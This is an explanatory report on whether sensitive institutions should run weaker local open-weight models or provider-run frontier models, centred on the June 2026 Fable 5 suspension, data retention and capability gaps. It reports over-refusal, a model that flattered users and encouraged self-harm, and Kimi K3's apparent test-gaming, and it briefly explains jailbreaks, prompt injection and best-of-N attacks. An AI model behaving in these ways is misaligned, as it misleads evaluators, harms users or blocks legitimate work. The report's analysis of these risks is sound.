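# Safety tradeoffs when sensitive sectors run weaker local AI models instead of frontier ones

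## The choice between local and provider-run models, and what counts as risk

Institutions that hold confidential records, such as hospitals, ministries and armed forces, can use a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) in two main ways. They can send text over a network to a provider-run model, which its maker or a cloud company operates and can change, monitor or withdraw. Or they can choose local deployment, in which the model runs on servers they control and no data go to its maker.

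A European hospital that wants help with discharge letters, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home, could use an American company's frontier model, one of the most capable available. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes this route as the fastest to start and says it needs almost no hardware on the buyer's side, but the data have to leave the buyer's network. The hospital could instead download a smaller model and run it on its own servers. Patient records would then stay on its network, and no foreign company or government could switch the model off. But the hospital would usually have to accept a less capable model, and it would take over safety work that the American company would otherwise do.

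A ministry with tax files or diplomatic correspondence faces much the same choice. Both hope the local model will give them what is often called sovereignty, the ability to keep using a system and to keep its data private without another party's consent. *AI openness*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, mentions health care and national security as sectors where data may be too sensitive to share with third parties. Most governments decide use by use. Lu and colleagues find that they tend to buy commercial services for routine tasks and keep tighter control over critical ones.

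### What the institution downloads

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces from a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. "Open-weight" means less than "open source" normally does. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many makers who publish weights withhold the training data or part of the code. A hospital can run and change such a model but cannot reproduce it from scratch.

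The first and most expensive round of training teaches a model language and facts from an enormous body of text. Later rounds shape its behaviour. One of these, refusal training, teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as a request to write a computer virus. Refusal training can fail when a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model answer what it would otherwise refuse. It can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, the model may refuse to tell a hospital pharmacist the fatal dose of a painkiller. Developers look for these faults by red-teaming, which means attacking the system to find its weaknesses, either before or during use.

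Many models now work as agents that open files, read email and carry out tasks. Outsiders can exploit this through agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the model reads while working, such as an email, and the model follows them. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

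An institution that has downloaded a model can also modify it. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use a few thousand old discharge letters so that the model picks up the hospital's writing style. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Both methods change the weights that refusal training adjusted, and the institution can use either without the maker's knowledge.

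### Local, open-weight, domestic and weak

"Local", "open-weight", "domestic" and "weak" describe different properties of a model, though people often use them interchangeably. "Local" refers to where the model runs, and "open-weight" to what its maker has published. A domestic model is one built by an organisation in the institution's own country. A model is weak only in comparison with current frontier models.

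Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a strong open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model came out in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index of general ability, against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Users could not run it locally at first. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI offered the model over its own network service and promised the weights by 4 November, so a hospital that signed up on the first day would have sent its records to Moonshot.

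The weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* are now on the download site Hugging Face, where the model's page lists its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page sets the upper limit for a "small" open-weight model at 40 billion parameters, a seventieth of Kimi's size. A hospital with one or two servers will more likely choose a small model, so hardware budgets probably contribute as much as openness to the weakness of local models.

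The gap between local and frontier models also changes over time. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Newer closed models had come out in the meantime, and a downloaded model does not improve by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has measured the lag in hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, about level with closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months.

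A model can be domestic without being local. Lu and colleagues describe a French and German partnership with Mistral and SAP, in which the model runs in European data centres. For a ministry in Paris, that model is domestic, but the ministry reaches it over a network and does not control the servers. For a hospital in Chicago, the American frontier model is the domestic one. Local deployment does not strictly require open weights, since some firms, such as Cohere, sell private deployments of closed models.

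The dispute is about a common combination, an open-weight model that runs locally and is weaker than frontier models. The model's country of origin matters less than one might expect. If a French hospital runs a Chinese model on its own server, the Chinese maker receives no data and cannot shut the model off, although the hospital still depends on whatever the maker trained into the weights.

### Where the protection sits

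Safeguards can be built into a model's weights, placed around the model or run by the provider. Those in the weights, mainly refusal training, are called model-level safeguards. System-level safeguards are placed around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs, or a limit on which files an agent may open. At the provider, staff and software monitor what customers do and can act on it. A company that hosts its own model has controls that it does not have over downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal that argues against open release of the most capable systems, lists these controls: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model.

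Providers combine the layers because any one of them can fail. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Attackers can therefore still defeat a provider-run model's safeguards, but they have more layers to get through than with a local model.

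Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after a model is downloaded. Several of them work at Z.AI, the Chinese maker of the open-weight GLM models, which gives the admission some weight. A maker can ship filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users with access to the model can trivially disable them.

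Both judgements reflect the position of a developer worried about what strangers will do with a downloaded model. A hospital, by contrast, runs the model for its own staff. Its technicians could switch off a filter, but its nurses and clerks have access only to a chat window, so a filter on the hospital's server can restrict them much as a provider's would. The hospital can also do a modest version of what a provider does by keeping logs and closing employees' accounts, but somebody there has to build and maintain these safeguards.

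A provider's repairs are harder for an institution to replace when it runs a model locally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI cannot reverse. If someone finds a fault in it, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but every institution has to learn of the correction and install it. However, a provider that can repair a model can also change one that was working well for the customer.

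### Operational risk

Whether the hospital gains or loses by the exchange depends on what counts as a loss, and bank regulators already have a definition. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. This includes fines and legal settlements but excludes strategic and reputational damage.

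That boundary matters because part of the case for sovereignty is strategic. A ministry may dislike depending on a foreign supplier even in a year when nothing goes wrong. Under the Basel definition, that dependence is not an operational loss, but a day when the model fails to answer is. The definition also needs to be broadened for these sectors, because hospitals have to count harm to patients, and ministries wrongful decisions about citizens, as well as financial losses.

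Five kinds of loss cover most of what can go wrong when an institution uses a language model, and each has a counterpart in the Basel Committee's list of loss events.

| Kind of loss | Example | Nearest entries in the Basel list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work | A summary omits a patient's allergy | Model or system misoperation |
| Misuse by users | A clerk has the model forge invoices | Internal fraud |
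| Outside attack | An email hijacks an agent, which forwards files to the sender | Hacking damage; theft of information |
| Data exposure | A provider's employee reads patient records | Breach of privacy; misuse of confidential information |
| Loss of service | A provider withdraws the model, or the hospital's own server fails | System failures; vendor disputes |

Some events fit two rows. For example, the hijacked agent in the third row also exposes data. It makes sense to file such an event under its cause so that it isn't counted twice. "Data exposure" then covers only leaks that result from where the institution stores or sends its data.

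Local control should mainly reduce the last two kinds of loss, including interruptions such as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it does not eliminate them. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational risk* (2026) guidelines, banks should assume that disruptions will occur and be able to deliver critical operations through them. This is sound advice for local servers too.

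All five are losses to the institution. Much of the writing on the dangers of open weights is instead about risk to the public, where a criminal downloads a model, strips out its refusal training and uses it for fraud, hacking or help with a weapon. Analysts often assess this by marginal risk, the risk an action adds to what would exist without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as one way to assess open-weight models, but warns that small increases can add up over time. When a hospital downloads a model already on the internet, the marginal risk to the public is close to zero, because the hospital's copy gives criminals nothing they lacked.

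Evidence that open weights help criminals does not by itself count against the hospital's choice, but other findings from the same literature do bear on it. Tse and colleagues list six risks that open release creates or makes worse. Four concern misuse, mostly by outsiders whom the developer can no longer see or stop. The other two are accidents that can happen to the hospital itself. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can erode its safety training, and a flaw in a popular model passes to the applications built on it.

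### The argument against local models

Set out in full, the case against local models in sensitive institutions has five premises.

1. The models that institutions run locally are weaker than frontier models and have fewer safeguards.
2. They have gone through less testing.
3. Institutions fine-tune them, which weakens their safeguards further.
4. In institutional use, these defects cause losses that a provider-run frontier model would have avoided.
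5. The losses that local control prevents are smaller.

Therefore, an institution that chooses a local model raises its operational risk.

Versions of the first three circulate widely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an article about GLM-5.2, says open-weight models are a few months behind the best models on capability and far behind on safety. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

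Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because those premises describe the models without showing that using them leads to losses. A model that will explain how to make a nerve agent has a serious defect, but it does the hospital no harm if nobody there asks. The fourth premise has to show that such defects lead to losses, which requires evidence about the work institutions actually give their models.

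The fifth is a comparison of expected losses, where an expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. It weighs the additional expected losses from wrong work, misuse and attack under the local model against the expected losses from data exposure and interrupted service that the institution avoids by running the model itself. A rare event can outweigh a frequent one if it does enough harm. For example, a one-in-fifty chance per year of losing a service that a whole ministry depends on may matter more than a weekly error that a clerk corrects in a minute.

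## What local control protects an institution from

Whether the losses that local control prevents are really the smaller ones depends on what a provider, or a government with power over the provider, can do to a customer. There are four dangers:

- Withdrawal of service: the provider stops serving the model, by its own choice or because a government orders it to.
- Disclosure to the provider: the provider's software stores the customer's text, or its employees read it.
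- Foreign legal reach: a court or agency in the provider's country makes the provider hand over the customer's data, even if the data sit on servers in the customer's own country.
- Change without consent: the provider alters the model, its filters or its terms while the customer relies on them.

These four risks call for different remedies. A contract can forbid the provider's employees from reading a hospital's prompts, but it cannot stop a government from ordering the provider to shut the model off. Servers in Paris can satisfy a rule about where data must stay, but an American company that runs them still has to obey American orders. Local deployment deals with all four risks, at least for a model the institution has already downloaded. The value of that protection depends on how often these risks occur and how much damage they do. The first large example came in June 2026.

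### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of approved organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a licence before any export of either model and treated remote use by a foreigner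 as an export. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including hospitals in the United States.

Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported, in an article carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that the government acted because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Officials believed someone had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

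Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. It argued that new releases would halt across the industry if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later disclosed that the technique came from researchers at Amazon, and that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's older Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting its position.

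The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that remote access to software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). For a customer, who was right about the jailbreak matters less than one department's ability to take a commercial model offline worldwide within hours. Any court ruling would have come long after the damage.

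The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it exempted trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing before release. That should make another surprise less likely, but it gives the government more say over when foreign customers get a model.

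European officials were restrained in public. Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman saying such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also took the episode as further evidence that Europe needs more technological sovereignty. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) was blunter and called the suspension the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about for months. It described the suspension as a cut-off for non-US users, though American customers had lost access as well.

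European researchers agreed that the suspension was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and operate its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not believe Europe can build competitors to Mythos or Fable, and would instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. The threats are essential to his proposal because a contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped anyone on 12 June, when the company was obeying an order from its own government.

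OpenAI's customers had a milder version of the same experience. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The next day, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with the government. The preview was for the United States only, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

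OpenAI said its compliance was voluntary and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The White House then cleared the model, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 9 July as the general release date. A French ministry therefore waited about two weeks longer than the favoured American organisations, but it kept everything it was already using.

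### What the suspension cost

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Fable 5 customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best general model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few institutions can have built much on it. Most customers only had to switch models and use a weaker one for 18 days.

Switching to another model could take considerable work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to customers, recommends looking for every tool that calls the suspended models, including tools that adopt a provider's latest model automatically. It also warns that a replacement may need a new review under the customer's data rules or validation procedures. A clerk drafting letters could switch quickly, but a hospital that had tested a clinical tool with one model might have to test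 it again with another before doctors could use it.

The June suspension lasted 18 days, or about 5% of a year. A hospital that responds by moving to a local model weaker than Opus 4.8 avoids 18 days on its second choice but uses a worse model all year. The suspension is a poor reason for that move unless the task is so easy that the weaker model does it equally well.

This arithmetic assumes that the provider keeps something running, which is not always the case. The French AI and Digital Council notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order. It also cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. In these cases the US government was acting against a country or a person, so switching to an older version of the same product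 wouldn't have helped. Neither would switching to another American supplier, which would have had to obey the same sanctions.

The probability of a complete cut-off therefore varies widely between institutions. An international court, or a ministry whose government is in a serious dispute with Washington, is at greater risk than a district hospital in an allied country. Even the council considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting unlikely. But one would probably hit many institutions in the same country on the same day. A hospital whose own server fails can send patients or paperwork to a neighbour, but not if the neighbour has lost the same model. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that a shutdown during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage Europe's economy if its processes had come to depend on strong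 AI.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Disclosure to the provider is a more routine risk than withdrawal because it can happen on any working day. Many institutions with confidential data used to rely on zero data retention, where the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer. Fable 5 came without that option. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic that overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements.

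Anthropic defended the rule as part of its protection against jailbreaks. Stored conversations let its staff study and fix new jailbreaks, though the company admitted that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers". Its help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks each message separately may block most of the variations and still miss that they belong to a single attack. To connect them, the provider has to keep the messages for some time.

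The same store would hold a hospital's discharge letters. Under Anthropic's rules, nobody at the company can read retained conversations by default. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

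Most confidential text should go unread under these rules, but some users are more exposed than others. Anthropic strengthened its filters for hacking and biology in particular, so a hospital's infectious disease laboratory or a defence ministry's cyber unit is more likely than most customers to trigger a flag with legitimate work, while an accountant in the same hospital has much less reason to worry. The laboratory's or cyber unit's text may also be among the last that its employer would want a foreign company's reviewer to read.

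Monitoring also gives the customer some protection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) mentions cases in which someone stole a business customer's login credentials and used them to misuse the model, which is hard to notice without a record of normal behaviour. It also announced a compromise that Anthropic worked out with more than 100 customers. The customer keeps the monitoring data in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the data for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer's staff, who investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack.

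The retention terms in late November 2026 were more favourable to sensitive institutions than those in June, though less settled. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, 30-day data retention remains the default for the Fable and Mythos models, including the newest, Fable 5.2. While Anthropic introduces the new system in phases, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but the company may change or withdraw this temporary arrangement. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has announced zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. Older Claude models keep their previous terms. A hospital may therefore be able to use a Fable model with zero retention today, but it should not plan a five-year system around the offer.

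Even the new system changes only where the copy is stored. Each prompt still goes to servers outside the hospital for processing, where automated filters check it. With local deployment, no outside provider receives the prompts, but the hospital also loses the provider's help in detecting attacks.

### Foreign legal reach

A court can also demand stored records. A provider that keeps 30 days of traffic always has a month of records to hand over, far more than if it deleted each prompt at once. A retention rule meant to stop hackers therefore exposes more data to foreign legal demands.

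Cloud companies sell several products as an answer to this. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI market as sovereign. In the simplest type of sovereign cloud, the American company still owns and operates the infrastructure but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time, after which Microsoft cannot read the data. In another type, a company from the customer's country operates the infrastructure.

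Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the technical controls leave customers exposed to American jurisdiction. It is hard to read them otherwise, because the companies would not need to offer compensation for disclosures that their technology made impossible.

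Encryption protects a record in storage, but a language model can summarise the record only after some machine decrypts it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by shielding data in a machine's memory from the company that operates the machine, but it does nothing to keep the service running. The French AI and Digital Council notes that hosting data and computing power in France may help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent American services from being cut off.

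If a hospital in Lyon owns its server and employs the people who run it, an American order to the model's maker can't obtain the hospital's text, because the maker has never held it. French courts can still demand it. The benefit also depends on where the hospital keeps the rest of its data. If the patient records are already in an American company's cloud, running the model locally protects only the prompts and answers, and sending those to the same company would add little risk. A foreign ministry that keeps all its correspondence on its own network would give up much more protection by sending its prompts to an American company.

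### Changes to a model in use

Fable 5 had changed slightly when it returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found, and reported that it did so in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When a request is flagged, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, so a ministry's programmer who had chosen the stronger model would now get the weaker one somewhat more often. According to Forrester, Anthropic said at launch that under 5% of sessions involved such a fallback.

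This change helped the public and slightly hurt that programmer, and customers could not choose to keep the old classifier. The retention rule was a similar change, made to the terms of service instead of the software. Neither did much harm to ordinary office work. The danger is greater when an institution such as a hospital has tested a tool and relies on the results, because a change by the provider can make those results outdated even if the hospital has changed nothing. A local model stays the same, including its faults, until the hospital changes it.

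### Dependence after the download

Local control gives the most protection for a model the institution already has. A ministry that was running an open-weight model on its own servers on 12 June would have noticed nothing, and no government can remotely recall the ministry's copy. But institutions also need successor models, replacement hardware and, often, a company to supply both, and other parties can withhold all of these.

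American law may even make it easier to block a future open-weight model than to block remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a foreigner who sends a prompt and receives a reply has received an export, since the user never sees the model's weights. The weights are probably controlled technology, but the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation. On that reading, published weights are fairly safe from export controls, while unpublished weights could be restricted.

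China could also restrict its models. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most capable models. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, but there was no timeline, and it was not certain that any limits would follow. Moonshot AI has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the talks had not led to a general ban by this autumn.

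The restriction could equally come from the buyer's own government. Parts of the Trump administration wanted to ban advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), and the Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese AI companies to a trade blacklist. Under such a restriction, an American hospital with a Chinese model on its server might be unable to obtain the next version lawfully.

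Companies can close their models without any government asking them to. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) examined 50 language model projects backed by governments outside the United States and China, using data up to January 2026. Of the 40 projects that disclosed how they were built, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and four did both. The 23 projects that used an existing model named 36 models, counting repeats. Llama, from the American company Meta, accounted for 14 of the 36, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five.

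Meta has since built a new model, Muse Spark, and its AI chief has said that it is not suitable for open release in its current form. Chavez also sees signs that Alibaba is becoming less open. The analysis names national models from Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile, all derived from Llama. These models will keep working, but their developers may need a different base for the next versions. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argued in The Decoder that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights, so Europe needs several providers of its own.

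Hardware creates a similar dependence. Most advanced AI chips come from the American company Nvidia, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls on these chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. If a government imposes such controls, a hospital's existing chips keep working, but the hospital may be unable to replace a broken one or buy enough for a larger model.

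In the Stanford survey, Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the big American companies' sovereignty products give customers more control over data and infrastructure but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on those companies. Most smaller firms that sell sovereign AI also build on foreign foundations. The researchers consider complete self-sufficiency practically impossible. They advise governments to widen their choice of suppliers, including through open-source AI, while keeping access to frontier models.

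That advice suits a hospital as well as a state, because institutions that run local models still depend on developers for new ones, but would feel the loss of that supply slowly. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of a letter they had never seen. If Meta or a Chinese company stops publishing weights, an institution keeps its current model and has months or years to find another. A model that was good enough for discharge letters in 2026 will probably still be good enough in 2028. A ministry's cyber defence team has less time, since its opponents will be using newer models.

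## What a weaker model gets wrong and what a stronger one can damage

Keeping a model for years is little use if it makes too many mistakes. Local control doesn't prevent mistakes, and a hospital that accepts a weaker model in exchange for control should expect more of them, though how many more depends on the task. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose letter took Fable 5 offline in June. But it publishes its methods, and several of its results favour Chinese models.

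### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

On 16 June 2026, four days after that letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Its results on refusals and hijacking were mixed. Its capability scores, in per cent, depended heavily on the kind of task:

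| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
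| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All four models score close to the maximum on school mathematics. GLM-5.2 scores slightly above Opus 4.8 on the graduate science questions, but the difference is within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 reaches about half of Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but any hospital could buy GPT-5.5, which does nearly as well on PortBench.

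CAISI wrote the PortBench software test itself and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained their models on the answers. The other four tests are public. Z.ai places GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

PortBench tasks are also long. The model has to rewrite a whole program, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A difference in accuracy that is hard to notice in a single answer can therefore have a large effect on how often a model completes the job. If a job has 50 steps and each has to be right, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes it about 60% of the time, while one that gets 98% right completes it about 36% of the time.

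A discharge letter is short, which favours the weaker model. But no public test has ever contained that patient's record, so high scores on well-known exams are weak evidence of how well the model will handle the letter.

The overall comparison with GPT-5.2 hides this contrast. CAISI calculates it with item response theory, a statistical method developed for testing people. The method gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task ten times out of eleven.

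CAISI fitted the method to 35 models and 15 tests. The method gives each model a single number, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is level on mathematics but far behind on unfamiliar software. A ministry told only that the model is "six months behind" can't tell which work will suffer.

### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the British and American institutes had models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models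 had finished it in six and seven.

In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Most hospitals have no use for a model that attacks networks, but a defence ministry that wants to find its own weaknesses before an enemy does would be worse off with Kimi K3 than with one of the best models.

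The evidence closest to medicine comes from LatchBio, a biology software company. Its *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 matches GPT-5.6 and Mythos on coding scores, but performs about as well as Opus 4.6, a model from February, on nearly all of the company's tests in drug research and biological data analysis. LatchBio also read many of the 2,544 runs and found that Kimi K3 repeatedly mentioned a "grader", even where there was none. This suggests that its training was aimed partly at passing tests. If so, its public scores overstate how useful it is at work.

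Artificial Analysis (2026) found something similar when it rebuilt its index of general ability on 27 October, introducing harder tests and basing 60% of the index on questions or answers that developers cannot see. The old index had put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October successor to Kimi K3, only 3 points behind the leader. On the new index, Kimi scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, a gap of 12 points. Neither model had changed, so most of Kimi's apparent decline this autumn came from the new tests and not from newer competitors.

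Kimi's weights were not yet available that day. The best models that an institution could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much weaker than the same company's Opus 5.5, scored 36. On a set of scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 63%, DeepSeek's model 13%, and most open-weight models under 10%. But one open-weight model, Kimi, had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests.

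The gap also depends on what the institution would otherwise have bought. Providers let customers choose how much computing a model uses for each answer. At the lowest setting, Opus 5.5 scored 35 and cost $0.98 per task, and at the highest it scored 58 and cost $10.04. A hospital that would have chosen the lowest setting gives up only three points by running one of the models that scored 32. It could gain 11 points by running Kimi, whose weights Moonshot AI has now published, if it can run a model of that size.

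### Why local models are often small

Most hospitals cannot run the largest models locally. A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the memory of graphics processors, the specialised chips that do the calculations. At one byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 gigabytes, and a model with one trillion needs 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes.

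The smaller model therefore fits on one chip with plenty of room left. The trillion-parameter model needs at least eight chips, usually a full server. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so it needs at least 20 chips, or three such servers. Its licence is not an obstacle, because the special conditions for large commercial users do not apply to an organisation's internal use.

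These figures cover only the parameters. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, and more of it for each additional user. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next word may need different parameters. A hospital that wants its service to keep running when a server breaks also has to buy a spare.

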